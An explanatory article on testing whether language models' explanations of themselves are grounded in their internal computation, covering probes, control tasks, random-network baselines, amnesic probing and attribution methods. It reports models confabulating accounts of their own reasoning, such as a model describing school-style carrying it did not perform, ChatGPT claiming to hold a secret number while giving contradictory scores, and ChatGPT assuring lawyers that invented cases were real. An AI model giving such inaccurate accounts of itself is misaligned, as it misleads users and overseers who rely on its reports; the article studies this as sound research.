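# Finding where a neural network's self-explanations stop being grounded in its computation

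## What it means for a model's explanation of itself to be grounded

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. When a user asks the model why it gave an answer, what it means by a concept, or what state it is in, its reply is a self-explanation. These replies are nearly always fluent, but they may or may not depend on anything that happened inside the network. Researchers who can read and alter the network's internal numbers have begun to check this, one claim at a time.

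A simple addition problem shows the difficulty. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When the researchers asked how, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 for the tens. This explanation describes the method children learn at school, and its arithmetic is correct.

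The researchers also traced which internal features had led to the "95". A feature is a pattern of activity that often corresponds to something a person can name. They used an attribution graph, which maps which features drive which others, and found two parallel routes. One approximated the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 fed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into a feature for a sum near 92. The other route determined the last digit. A 6 at the end of one number and a 9 at the end of the other activated what amounts to an entry in a memorised addition table, which activated a feature for sums that end in 5.

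Both routes are needed to get the answer. Of the numbers that end in 5, such as 85, 95 and 105, the closest to 92 is 95. The two accounts differ on where the tens digit comes from. In the school method, 3 and 5 make only 8, so the 9 needs the carried 1. In the traced circuit, the 9 comes from the estimate of size, and no step in that estimate corresponds to carrying. The estimate can be quite rough, since any value between 90 and 100 still picks out 95.

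Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but its circuits for adding emerged as training automatically adjusted the network's weights, so its explanation need not match its computation.

The people who wrote such explanations are not always reliable about this either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often report whichever cause seems plausible, and are correct when that happens to be the real cause.

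In the addition case, the attribution graph describes a more readable stand-in for the model. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs capture a small fraction of what the network does. They found no carrying in the part of the computation they could see, which is good evidence against the model's account but not proof.

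### How the network produces an answer and then an explanation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token occupies a position, and the network processes every position through a stack of layers. The activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running total at each position, called the residual stream, through which the layers pass information. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, where it remains unless a later layer removes it. In large models the stream can be tens of thousands of numbers wide.

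Some components work only within one position, while attention heads move information between positions by reading from one token's residual stream and writing to another's. After the last layer, the network turns the final position's stream into probabilities for the next token. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again.

The network generates an explanation by the same procedure. The text now includes the "95" and the user's follow-up question, and the network runs on it with the same weights, one token at a time, until the explanation is complete. The network keeps no written log of the earlier calculation that it could look up.

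In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) concludes from this that a model cannot explain how it produced an output. Generating the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", a series of next-token predictions that fit the request. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, parameters or activations that went into the original output. If the model cannot draw on that information while it generates the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. Sarkar argues that asking for the answer and explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanatory part of the reply still has no link to the mechanism. He proposes the word "exoplanations" for such text, since it stands outside what it claims to explain.

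Sarkar is concerned with practical harm. Lawyers in New York who had filed a brief full of invented cases tried to verify them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives Sarkar's argument as its first reason to doubt that self-explanations reflect the process behind a prediction.

Half of this is surely correct. An explanation is more sampled text, and writing it in the first person does not make it more trustworthy. But the impossibility claim depends entirely on the "if", which does not hold in general for activations. While the network writes its explanation, attention heads at each new position can read from the streams of earlier positions, including the one just before "95", where the features for "near 92" and "ends in 5" were active. Software that runs these models normally stores what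 attention needs from earlier positions, so later tokens use the same results that the network computed when it produced the answer.

This access is limited because an attention head reads an earlier position's residual stream only as it stood at the head's own layer. A result that first appears near the top layers can therefore reach only the top layers of later positions, where little computation remains to put it into words. The network may also not use the information it can access.

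Experiments that plant a known state inside a model suggest that its self-reports sometimes draw on its computation and sometimes fail to reflect it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found signs that some Claude models use stored activations from before a reply to judge whether they meant to give it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter open model by default almost always denied that anyone had planted a concept earlier in the conversation, even though its later layers carried a clear signal of it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether a model can be trained to describe its own internals, and to do so better than a different model could. All of this research assumes that a model's explanation can in principle be connected to its computation,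 but whether a particular claim is connected has to be tested.

### Plausible, faithful, grounded

Testing an explanation requires distinguishing its plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation sounds, or how closely it matches the way a person would reason. Faithfulness is how closely it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a model can answer wrongly and correctly describe the bad reasoning behind its answer, or it can offer a persuasive rationale that had no part in the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its sum is highly plausible, but much of it is unfaithful.

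Much of the model's explanation is ungrounded, though perhaps not all of it, since the model did combine a 6 and a 9 to settle the last digit. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should grade faithfulness by degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic. One way to grade an explanation is to split it into separate claims and check each one, which also shows which claims are ungrounded.

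Lindsey separates two requirements for a single claim a model makes about itself. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a correspondingly different description. A claim about the model's computation is grounded when it meets both requirements. When a transformer-based language model describes itself as one, the description is accurate but fails the second requirement, because the model learned the phrase in training and produces it without inspecting its own architecture. A confabulation is a fluent claim that is false or has no basis in what it describes.

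Lindsey adds two stricter conditions for calling a report introspective, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts all of Lindsey's conditions. First, the state's influence on the report must stay inside the network rather than pass through text the model has already written. Second, the report must come from an internal representation of the state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. A grounded claim does not have to meet either condition. Suppose a model rereads several of its own odd sentences and concludes that something is pushing it towards one topic. The claim is grounded because it is accurate and depends on the model's state, even though anyone could have reached the same conclusion from the transcript.

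Explanations usually contain several claims, and these often form an explanation chain, in which each claim is offered as the reason for, or the meaning of, the one before. Suppose the questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku had continued, and it had said that the answer is 95 because the tens come to 9, that the tens come to 9 because of a carried 1, that the 1 is there because 6 and 9 make 15, and that 6 and 9 make 15 because they just do. The terminal claim is the last one in the chain, after which the model offers nothing further. Here it is the assertion that 6 and 9 just do make 15. The last grounded claim is the furthest claim along the chain that passes the tests of grounding.

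A model can continue well past its last grounded claim without any change of tone, and nothing in the text marks where that claim is. Grounded claims can also follow ungrounded ones. In the imagined chain, the carried 1 has no counterpart in the traced circuit, but the later claim about 6 and 9 has at least a partial one. A tester who stopped at the first failure would place the last grounded claim too early.

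### Where a claim can fail, and which test detects it

A model's statement "I carried the 1" could be ungrounded because its activations contain no carry, or because they contain one that contributes nothing to the answer. It could also be ungrounded if the carry does contribute, but the model would have written the same sentence without it. Each failure needs its own test, and passing one test is little evidence that the statement would pass the others.

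Researchers can test whether a model represents the content of its explanation by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) trained probes on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and found that simple linear ones could read carries, sums and individual digits, with different quantities becoming readable at successive layers. If that model explained a sum using the carrying method taught in school, the carry would pass this test. The same explanation from Claude 3.5 Haiku has no such support in the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced.

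A network may represent a quantity without using it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, include among their principles for the field that decoding information with an outside classifier, or probe, does not show that later stages of the network use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, gives a clear example. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions that cover the objects, yet replacing the activations there no longer changed the model's prediction. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a milder gap when it tested whether language models encode the broader category to which a term belongs. In Qwen3 14B, the category was often decodable, but the directions that encoded it only weakly controlled which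 word the model predicted. Two smaller Llama models scored fairly well on both measures.

Researchers therefore test whether a model uses an activation by changing, removing or swapping it and observing what happens to the output. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the table entry for 6 and 9, which is also active well outside arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts the year 1995, apparently by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. The model uses the entry for "6 plus 9" in that prediction, because when they swapped it with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction moved to 1998, which ends in the digit the new entry would give.

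Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues note that after researchers disable an attention head, later components can partly compensate for it, so a small effect does not prove that the head was unused. A large effect shows that a component matters, but not what it does. The counting study found the reverse of its final-layer result in the middle layers, where swapping activations flipped the prediction even when probes recovered little about the count. A probe may fail because the information is encoded in a form it cannot detect, so researchers should try an intervention before concluding that the model does not represent the information.

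In the remaining case, the content is present and used, but the report does not depend on it. This failure is the easiest to miss because the report is true. The statement that 6 and 9 make 15 is a fair description of part of what Claude 3.5 Haiku did. But the digits 6 and 9 are in the prompt, and a model that had memorized the school explanation could write the sentence from them without using the table entry. Lindsey and colleagues traced the features behind "95" but not those behind the words of the explanation, so their result does not show whether the explanation depended on the table entry.

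We can test whether an explanation is grounded by changing the model's internal state and checking whether the explanation changes too. For example, we could swap the table entry while the model computes the sum, so that the last digit comes out as 8, then leave the prompt unchanged and ask how the model reached its answer. If it still writes that 6 and 9 make 15, its claim about the ones digit was ungrounded, even though it was accurate on the original run. If the explanation shifts to match the new entry, it depends to some extent on the internal state, but part of that dependence could come from the model reading its altered answer. Holding the visible answer fixed would separate this indirect effect from a direct one.

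Even a report that changes with the model's state may depend on something less specific than what it describes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?* to reports in which models seem to detect tampering with their activations. A test that contains only normal trials and tampered ones can't distinguish "someone altered my activations" from "my current state is unusual", because both are true on exactly the same trials. The four open models they tested often reported tampering with their activations when the experimenters had manipulated only the input. On that evidence, the grounded part of the report is the claim that something is unusual.

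## Probing: is the thing the explanation names represented inside the model?

When a user asks a language model "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it will usually answer Austin. If asked how it got there, it will probably say that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The question never mentions Texas, so the model would have had to supply that step itself. Researchers can use a probe to look for a representation of Texas in the model's activations.

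### Training a probe for "Texas"

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study what each layer of a network contributes. To build one for Texas, a researcher writes several hundred questions of the Dallas kind about different cities, and labels each one 1 if the city is in Texas and 0 if it is not. The researcher runs the model on every question and saves the activation at one layer and one position, such as the last token of the question. Call this list of numbers h. The probe turns it into a probability that the state is Texas:

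p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by the corresponding weight in w, sums the results, and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps this total, z, to a value p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the Texas questions and low for the others. The language model's weights stay fixed.

The researcher then tests the probe on questions it was not trained on. Its accuracy needs a baseline, because if only one question in ten concerns Texas, a probe that always answers "no" scores 90%. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the network a probe can start to detect that a question concerns Texas.

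Suppose the probe scores 95% in the middle layers, on a set where half the questions concern Texas. This would show that a weighted sum of those activations can separate Texas questions from the rest, but not that the network uses this information to reach "Austin", or that the word "Texas" in the explanation depends on it. The probe could even be detecting that the model is about to say "Austin", rather than detecting Texas, because every question about a Texas city in this set has that answer. Adding questions about the same state with a different answer, such as the largest city in the state containing Dallas, would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

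There is good evidence that models represent the middle step for this question. Lindsey and colleagues traced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, looked for it in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. They wrote 100 capital-city questions, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. They then had another language model sort the most influential features in each attribution graph into groups by meaning, rather than training probes. This produced a group for the correct state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two of the other three, the features were there but the automatic sorting had missed them.

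Suppressing those features made the right answer less likely, and researchers can go further by swapping Texas for another state. But Patel and colleagues did not ask Gemma to explain its answer, so their result doesn't show whether its explanation would depend on those features.

### What else can produce a high score

A probe learns from labelled data and can learn things nobody meant to test. If the test questions are new but mention cities from the training data, the probe could have memorised which cities had the label 1. It would then only need to identify the city from the activation.

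*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. A control task keeps the same inputs but gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The labels don't depend on any linguistic property, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. The measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

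For the Texas probe, a coin flip for each city would supply the control labels. The figures below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Illustrative probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 94% | 58% | 36 points |
| Small neural network | 96% | 93% | 3 points |

The neural network probe scores 96% on the real task and the linear probe scores 94%. But the neural network probe does almost as well when the labels are meaningless, so its score is weak evidence that the activations systematically separate Texas from other states. The linear probe's score is better evidence because that probe is much less able to memorise labels.

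Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on random ones, and the difference gives a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second but more selective on the second, so which layer looked best depended on the measure.

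Low selectivity can be due to the activations as well as the probe, because an activation that clearly encodes which word is present makes any word-by-word labelling easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, after its method scored 74.48% on a control task even though other tests suggested that the method itself could learn little. A stricter precaution is to keep whole cities out of the training set, since learning Houston's random label doesn't help the probe predict Dallas's.

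Researchers still use control tasks on current models, and they now design the random labels to test for the specific shortcut they are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

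A control task does not show whether the result depends on the network's training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

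Méloux and colleagues produced the equivalent for language models. They replaced all the weights in BERT, a language model from 2018, with random numbers and ran it on film reviews. A probe could still tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. The random network had learned nothing, but it passed along enough information about the words in each review for the probe to find a pattern.

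Their remedy is to test each finding against an explicit alternative, such as "a network with this architecture and random weights would give the same result". The researcher builds B randomised networks, trains the same probe on each, and counts how many score at least as well as the probe on the real network. If that count is k, then

p-value = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised networks, three of which match the real score, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them matches the real score.

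When Méloux and colleagues applied this test to the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than random guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network looks up for each token before its first layer.

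In their third experiment, which bears directly on the Dallas example, Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, another small open model. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers improved on the embeddings slightly. So a probe that detects "Texas" at the word "Dallas" may be finding information that was already in the word's embedding. A researcher who wants to show that the network computed the state should keep the embeddings, randomise the layers above them, and report how much the trained layers add.

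Méloux and colleagues describe it as a low bar for a probe to score higher on the trained network than on a random one. They also recommend comparisons with shuffled labels and with partly trained versions of the model, because each rules out a different explanation of the score. None of these comparisons shows that the network depends on what the probe found.

### Information the network does not need

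Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode information that is useless for their task in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one group of networks, every training sentence had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes predicted tense from these networks about as well as from networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. For one architecture, the scores were 82.2% and 82.4% respectively, against a chance level of 50%.

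Much of this came from the word embeddings, which Ravichander and colleagues took from another source. When they started from random embeddings instead, the scores fell to just over 60%, but the two groups still matched. In a simpler experiment, the networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could still tell whether a string contained a "c". These networks were small and predate today's language models, but a larger network has more room for information it doesn't need. In the letter experiment, probes detected the "c" less accurately in smaller networks.

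Amnesic probing addresses the problem by erasing the information and checking whether behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, start with a trained linear probe and remove from each activation the part that lies along its weights. With a single set of weights w, the new activation is

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Now w · h′ is always zero, so the probe gives the same output for every input. Other directions may still encode the property, so the researchers train a new probe on the altered activations and remove its direction too. They repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered activations to the rest of the model.

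Elazar and colleagues tried this on BERT's final layer. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information cut its accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 12.3%. Erasing the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%, so some of the damage came from removing so much of the activation, but most came from which directions they removed. Probes identified where phrases start and end with 85% and 83% accuracy, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since this experiment covers only what happens after the final one. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much the model relied on the property.

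The random-direction comparison is essential to the method, and the original erasure procedure does not always pass it. For grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions, nearly all of the activation, and removing 738 random ones did almost as much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares the original procedure with two more precise ones. In two of its three cases, removing random directions had more effect than the original procedure, but it never had more effect than the newer methods.

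In the Dallas example, amnesic probing would mean erasing the information that distinguishes Texas from other states at one point in the network, then checking whether the model still answers Austin. If it does, and the erasure was complete, the explanation names a step that the answer did not depend on at that point.

### When the probe and the report disagree

All of these precautions matter when researchers compare a probe's reading with what the model says about itself. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) makes this comparison for questions such as "rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9". It studies eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with another language model playing the user.

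They built probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, they had the model answer neutral questions under an instruction to be happy and again under an instruction to be sad, then used the difference between the average activations as the probe's direction. They checked in two ways that the probes measured something relevant. Pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the model's replies in the expected way, according to a separate judge model. Replies written under instructions to be happy, interested and so on also scored higher on the matching probe.

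At every turn, Martorell and Bianchi asked the model for a rating, then deleted the question and answer so that they could not affect the rest of the conversation. Over ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe scores for the same states fell. Within a turn, the probe score from just before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, even in the cases where the two were significantly and positively related.

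When the researchers read the probe after the question, just before the model produced its rating, the figure rose to 13.6%. The question itself moved the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far. Reading the probe only after the question would therefore make the rating look better than it is.

Pushing the model's activations along a probe's direction moved the rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings depend to some extent on the model's internal state. But the rating was most closely related to the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32, and larger models did no better. A model's rating of its own happiness is therefore poor evidence of how happy it was, in the probe's sense, during the conversation.

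The main doubt about this conclusion is that the probes may detect the emotion a reply expresses rather than a state behind it, and that the reading taken after the question may partly reflect the rating the model is about to give. Martorell and Bianchi reply that a rating that fails to track even the emotion in the model's last message is a bad measure of that emotion. This seems right, at least for models of this size asked for a single number without any reasoning.

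The mismatch can be much larger. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) added a "pain" direction to the activations of open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked the models what had changed. Just before the report, a probe could tell this direction from a similar one for sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, yet Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials.

The high probe score is unsurprising because Ferrara had put the signal there, but it does show that the signal was still present when the model began its report. After some extra training, two smaller models also learned to report the signal perfectly on new tasks, so the information was in a form they could have used. It is less clear that the signal represents pain. When the models completed the phrase "I feel:" with this direction applied, they wrote words like "guilty" and "worthless" and never mentioned physical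 pain. A model might reasonably not call that pain, but without extra training Qwen2.5-32B said in every report that nothing had changed.

Models can also fail to report content that nobody planted. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six open models definitions and asked for the words. Given a definition of unilateralism, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times in a row, and after the researchers rejected that answer, it responded that it did not know the word. When they told it the word begins with "u", it produced "unilateralism" in 20 of 20 attempts. The evidence that the model had the word comes from its response to this hint, not from a probe.

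Xia and colleagues used probes to predict which words a model would fail to produce. The probes did better than chance, while the confidence that the models stated in advance did not. But the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word predicted failure better than any of the probes did. The probes may therefore have detected how hard the word was rather than anything about the model's own state. These results don't show that the models represent their own coming failures without reporting them.

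### Content that a model reports and nobody can find

The opposite mismatch occurs when a model reports something that appears not to be represented inside it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "carried 1" is one example. In another, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026, *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*) asked ChatGPT's voice mode to think of a secret five-digit number and score their guesses by how many digits were right. In all five games it said it had chosen a number, and in all five its scores contradicted one another by the seventh turn. At one point it rejected the only number that still fitted all its earlier answers. At the end it either named a number that most of its scores ruled out or said it had forgotten.

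Kocakir and Ugurdag argue that the number never existed. The activations that a model stores during a conversation depend only on its weights and the text so far, and the only random step is the software's choice of each token. The activations therefore contain no record of a random choice that the model never writes down.

This is correct for random choices, but the network could also compute a secret number from the text of the request, without any randomness, and later positions could read it from the stored activations. The contradictions alone don't prove that there was no secret number, since a model could hold one and score guesses against it badly. But together with the endings of the games, they make it very unlikely that one fixed number determined the answers.

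A probe could test this more directly in an open model. Researchers could train it to read the digits in conversations where a hidden instruction supplies the number, then apply it to conversations where the model only says it has picked one. If the probe found no number, the model's claim would look even weaker, but it could still be true.

### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A linear probe can miss information that is present in the activation. Suppose two numbers in the activation encode the state. For Texas they are either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and for other states they are either (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for Texas and −1 for every other state, so the activation fully determines whether the state is Texas. But no weighted sum can separate the two groups, so a linear probe will get at least one of the four combinations wrong. The network's later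 layers are not restricted to weighted sums, so they could still use this information.

Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe scores no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information. This holds only if the probe can detect every form of the information that the model can use. Ravichander and colleagues say more cautiously that a negative result can mean more than a positive one. How much it means depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for the information.

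A probe can also fail for more ordinary reasons. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, or used too few examples. The questions used to train the probe may differ too much from the conversation in which the model gave its explanation. The probe can also become less accurate if developers continue to train the model after the probe is fitted.

A failure to find the content is more informative if the researcher also runs a positive control. The researcher can check that the method finds the content in prompts where it is certainly present, such as questions that say "Dallas, Texas". If the same method finds nothing at any layer or position in the original question, there is good reason to doubt the explanation's middle step. An intervention could still provide evidence for that step, as in the middle layers of the image models that count objects.

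## Attribution and intervention: did the thing named affect the answer?

If a model's explanation for answering "Austin" is that Dallas is in Texas, the explanation implies that the model's representation of Texas helped produce the answer. Researchers check such explanations by intervening on the model's activations and by using feature attribution, which scores how much each input or internal feature contributed to an output.

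### Dividing the credit for an answer

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. It can be zero even for an input that matters. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. When x is 2, the gradient is zero, but setting x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The baseline represents the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, an embedding made entirely of zeros. The score for input i is

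IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the network's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

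Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. The players join one at a time, in every possible order, and each player's share is the average amount it adds when it joins. For a language model, the players can be the words of a prompt and the proceeds the probability of an answer:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

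The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Here is the calculation for two features, using invented figures. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a probability of 0 when the prompt contains neither "Dallas" nor "capital", 0.2 with "Dallas" alone, 0 with "capital" alone, and 0.9 with both. If we add "Dallas" first, the probability rises by 0.2, and adding "capital" then raises it by another 0.7. If we add "capital" first, the probability stays at 0, and adding "Dallas" then raises it by 0.9.

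- Dallas: (0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55
- capital: (0.7 + 0) / 2 = 0.35

The two shares add up to 0.9. A 20-word prompt has more than a million subsets, so tools such as SHAP estimate Shapley values instead of computing them exactly.

Both methods divide the whole output among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. Take F = x₁ × x₂², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Integrated gradients give x₁ a third of the credit and x₂ two thirds. Shapley values give each of them half, because the output stays at zero unless both are present. Neither result is wrong. Integrated gradients raise both inputs together, and the output is more sensitive to x₂ along the way, while Shapley values use only inputs that are fully present or fully absent. If a model's self-explanation were that x₂ mattered most, integrated gradients would confirm it but Shapley values would not.

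### Attribution maps that hardly depended on the network

Attribution scores can also look right without depending on what the network learned. For image classifiers, researchers often display the scores as a map that highlights the highest-scoring pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests of such maps. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on randomly shuffled labels. If a map explains what the network learned, both changes should alter it considerably.

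Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and a hybrid, Guided GradCAM, failed, so their maps could not have explained what the network had learned. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Guided Backpropagation failed because it discards every negative gradient as it works backwards from the output, which turns it into something close to an edge detector. An edge detector outlines the bird in a photograph whatever the network's weights are, and people find the outline convincing because they would also have pointed to the bird. The outline also stayed visible under a method that multiplies each gradient by the input, because the multiplication copies part of the picture into the map. Integrated gradients include a similar multiplication.

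*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the randomisation test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed. A failure on ordinary photographs may therefore reflect the photographs as much as the method. The test is still a useful minimum, much like the random-network baselines researchers use for probes.

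### Checking the words that a model lists

A self-explanation can take the same form as an attribution, as when a user asks which words of a film review led the model to call it negative and the model lists a few. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested such lists without access to the network's internals. They asked the model which words it needed to determine the answer, and replaced those words in the text with a redaction mark. They asked the original question again in a new conversation, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the model still gave a definite answer, they counted the list as unfaithful. The new conversation matters because the earlier request could otherwise influence the model's answer.

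Results for these older models varied widely. Llama 2 70B gave mostly faithful lists on two of the four tasks (a simple puzzle about people's locations and a test of whether one text follows from another) but not on film reviews. Mistral 7B, a tenth of the size, did far better there than any other model. Madsen and colleagues conclude that self-explanations should not be trusted in general.

A list can fail this test even if every word in it mattered. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and the model lists only "superb". With "superb" removed, "wonderful" is enough for the model to answer "positive" again, so the list was incomplete but not false. A model can also pass without using any information about its own computation, since almost anyone would guess that "terrible" mattered in a negative review. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that imitates people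 well enough in both classifying and explaining would give consistent explanations.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to classify food recalls by hazard and film reviews by sentiment, and then to quote the phrases that had mattered most. They gave every token in a quoted phrase a score of 1 and every other token a score of almost 0. They then computed how closely these scores correlated with gradient and attention scores from inside the network for the same text, and with the phrases that human annotators had marked.

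They also masked the text a fifth at a time, starting with the tokens ranked most important, and then repeated the test starting with the least important. If the ranking is faithful, the answer should change early in the first case and late in the second. The quoted phrases matched human judgement well but did not fully reflect the models' decision process.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found the same gap in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. They suggest that the quoted words are the model's guess at an explanation, based on its training data. Lindsey and colleagues give the same account of why Claude 3.5 Haiku describes carrying the 1. This account also explains why the lists are plausible, since the training data contains many explanations written by people.

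The "true" scores in these comparisons are uncertain. Randl and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on 100 film-review texts that compared ChatGPT's own importance scores with those from two standard attribution methods. The three sets of scores often differed on which words mattered, and none was clearly better than the others. A low correlation between a self-explanation and one attribution method is therefore weak evidence against the explanation. A masking test gives better evidence because it measures what the model does, though incomplete lists are still a problem.

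*Mind the Gap* had more success with counterfactual explanations, in which the model rewrites the text so that its answer would change. The rewrites often left the answer unchanged, but this is easy to check by having the model classify them. The researchers sampled several candidates at high temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and kept those that changed the answer. They also give a formula for estimating how many attempts are needed. A simple estimate of this kind assumes that each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.3, nine attempts give a chance of about 96%. On average, the procedure was 16 times faster than SHAP.

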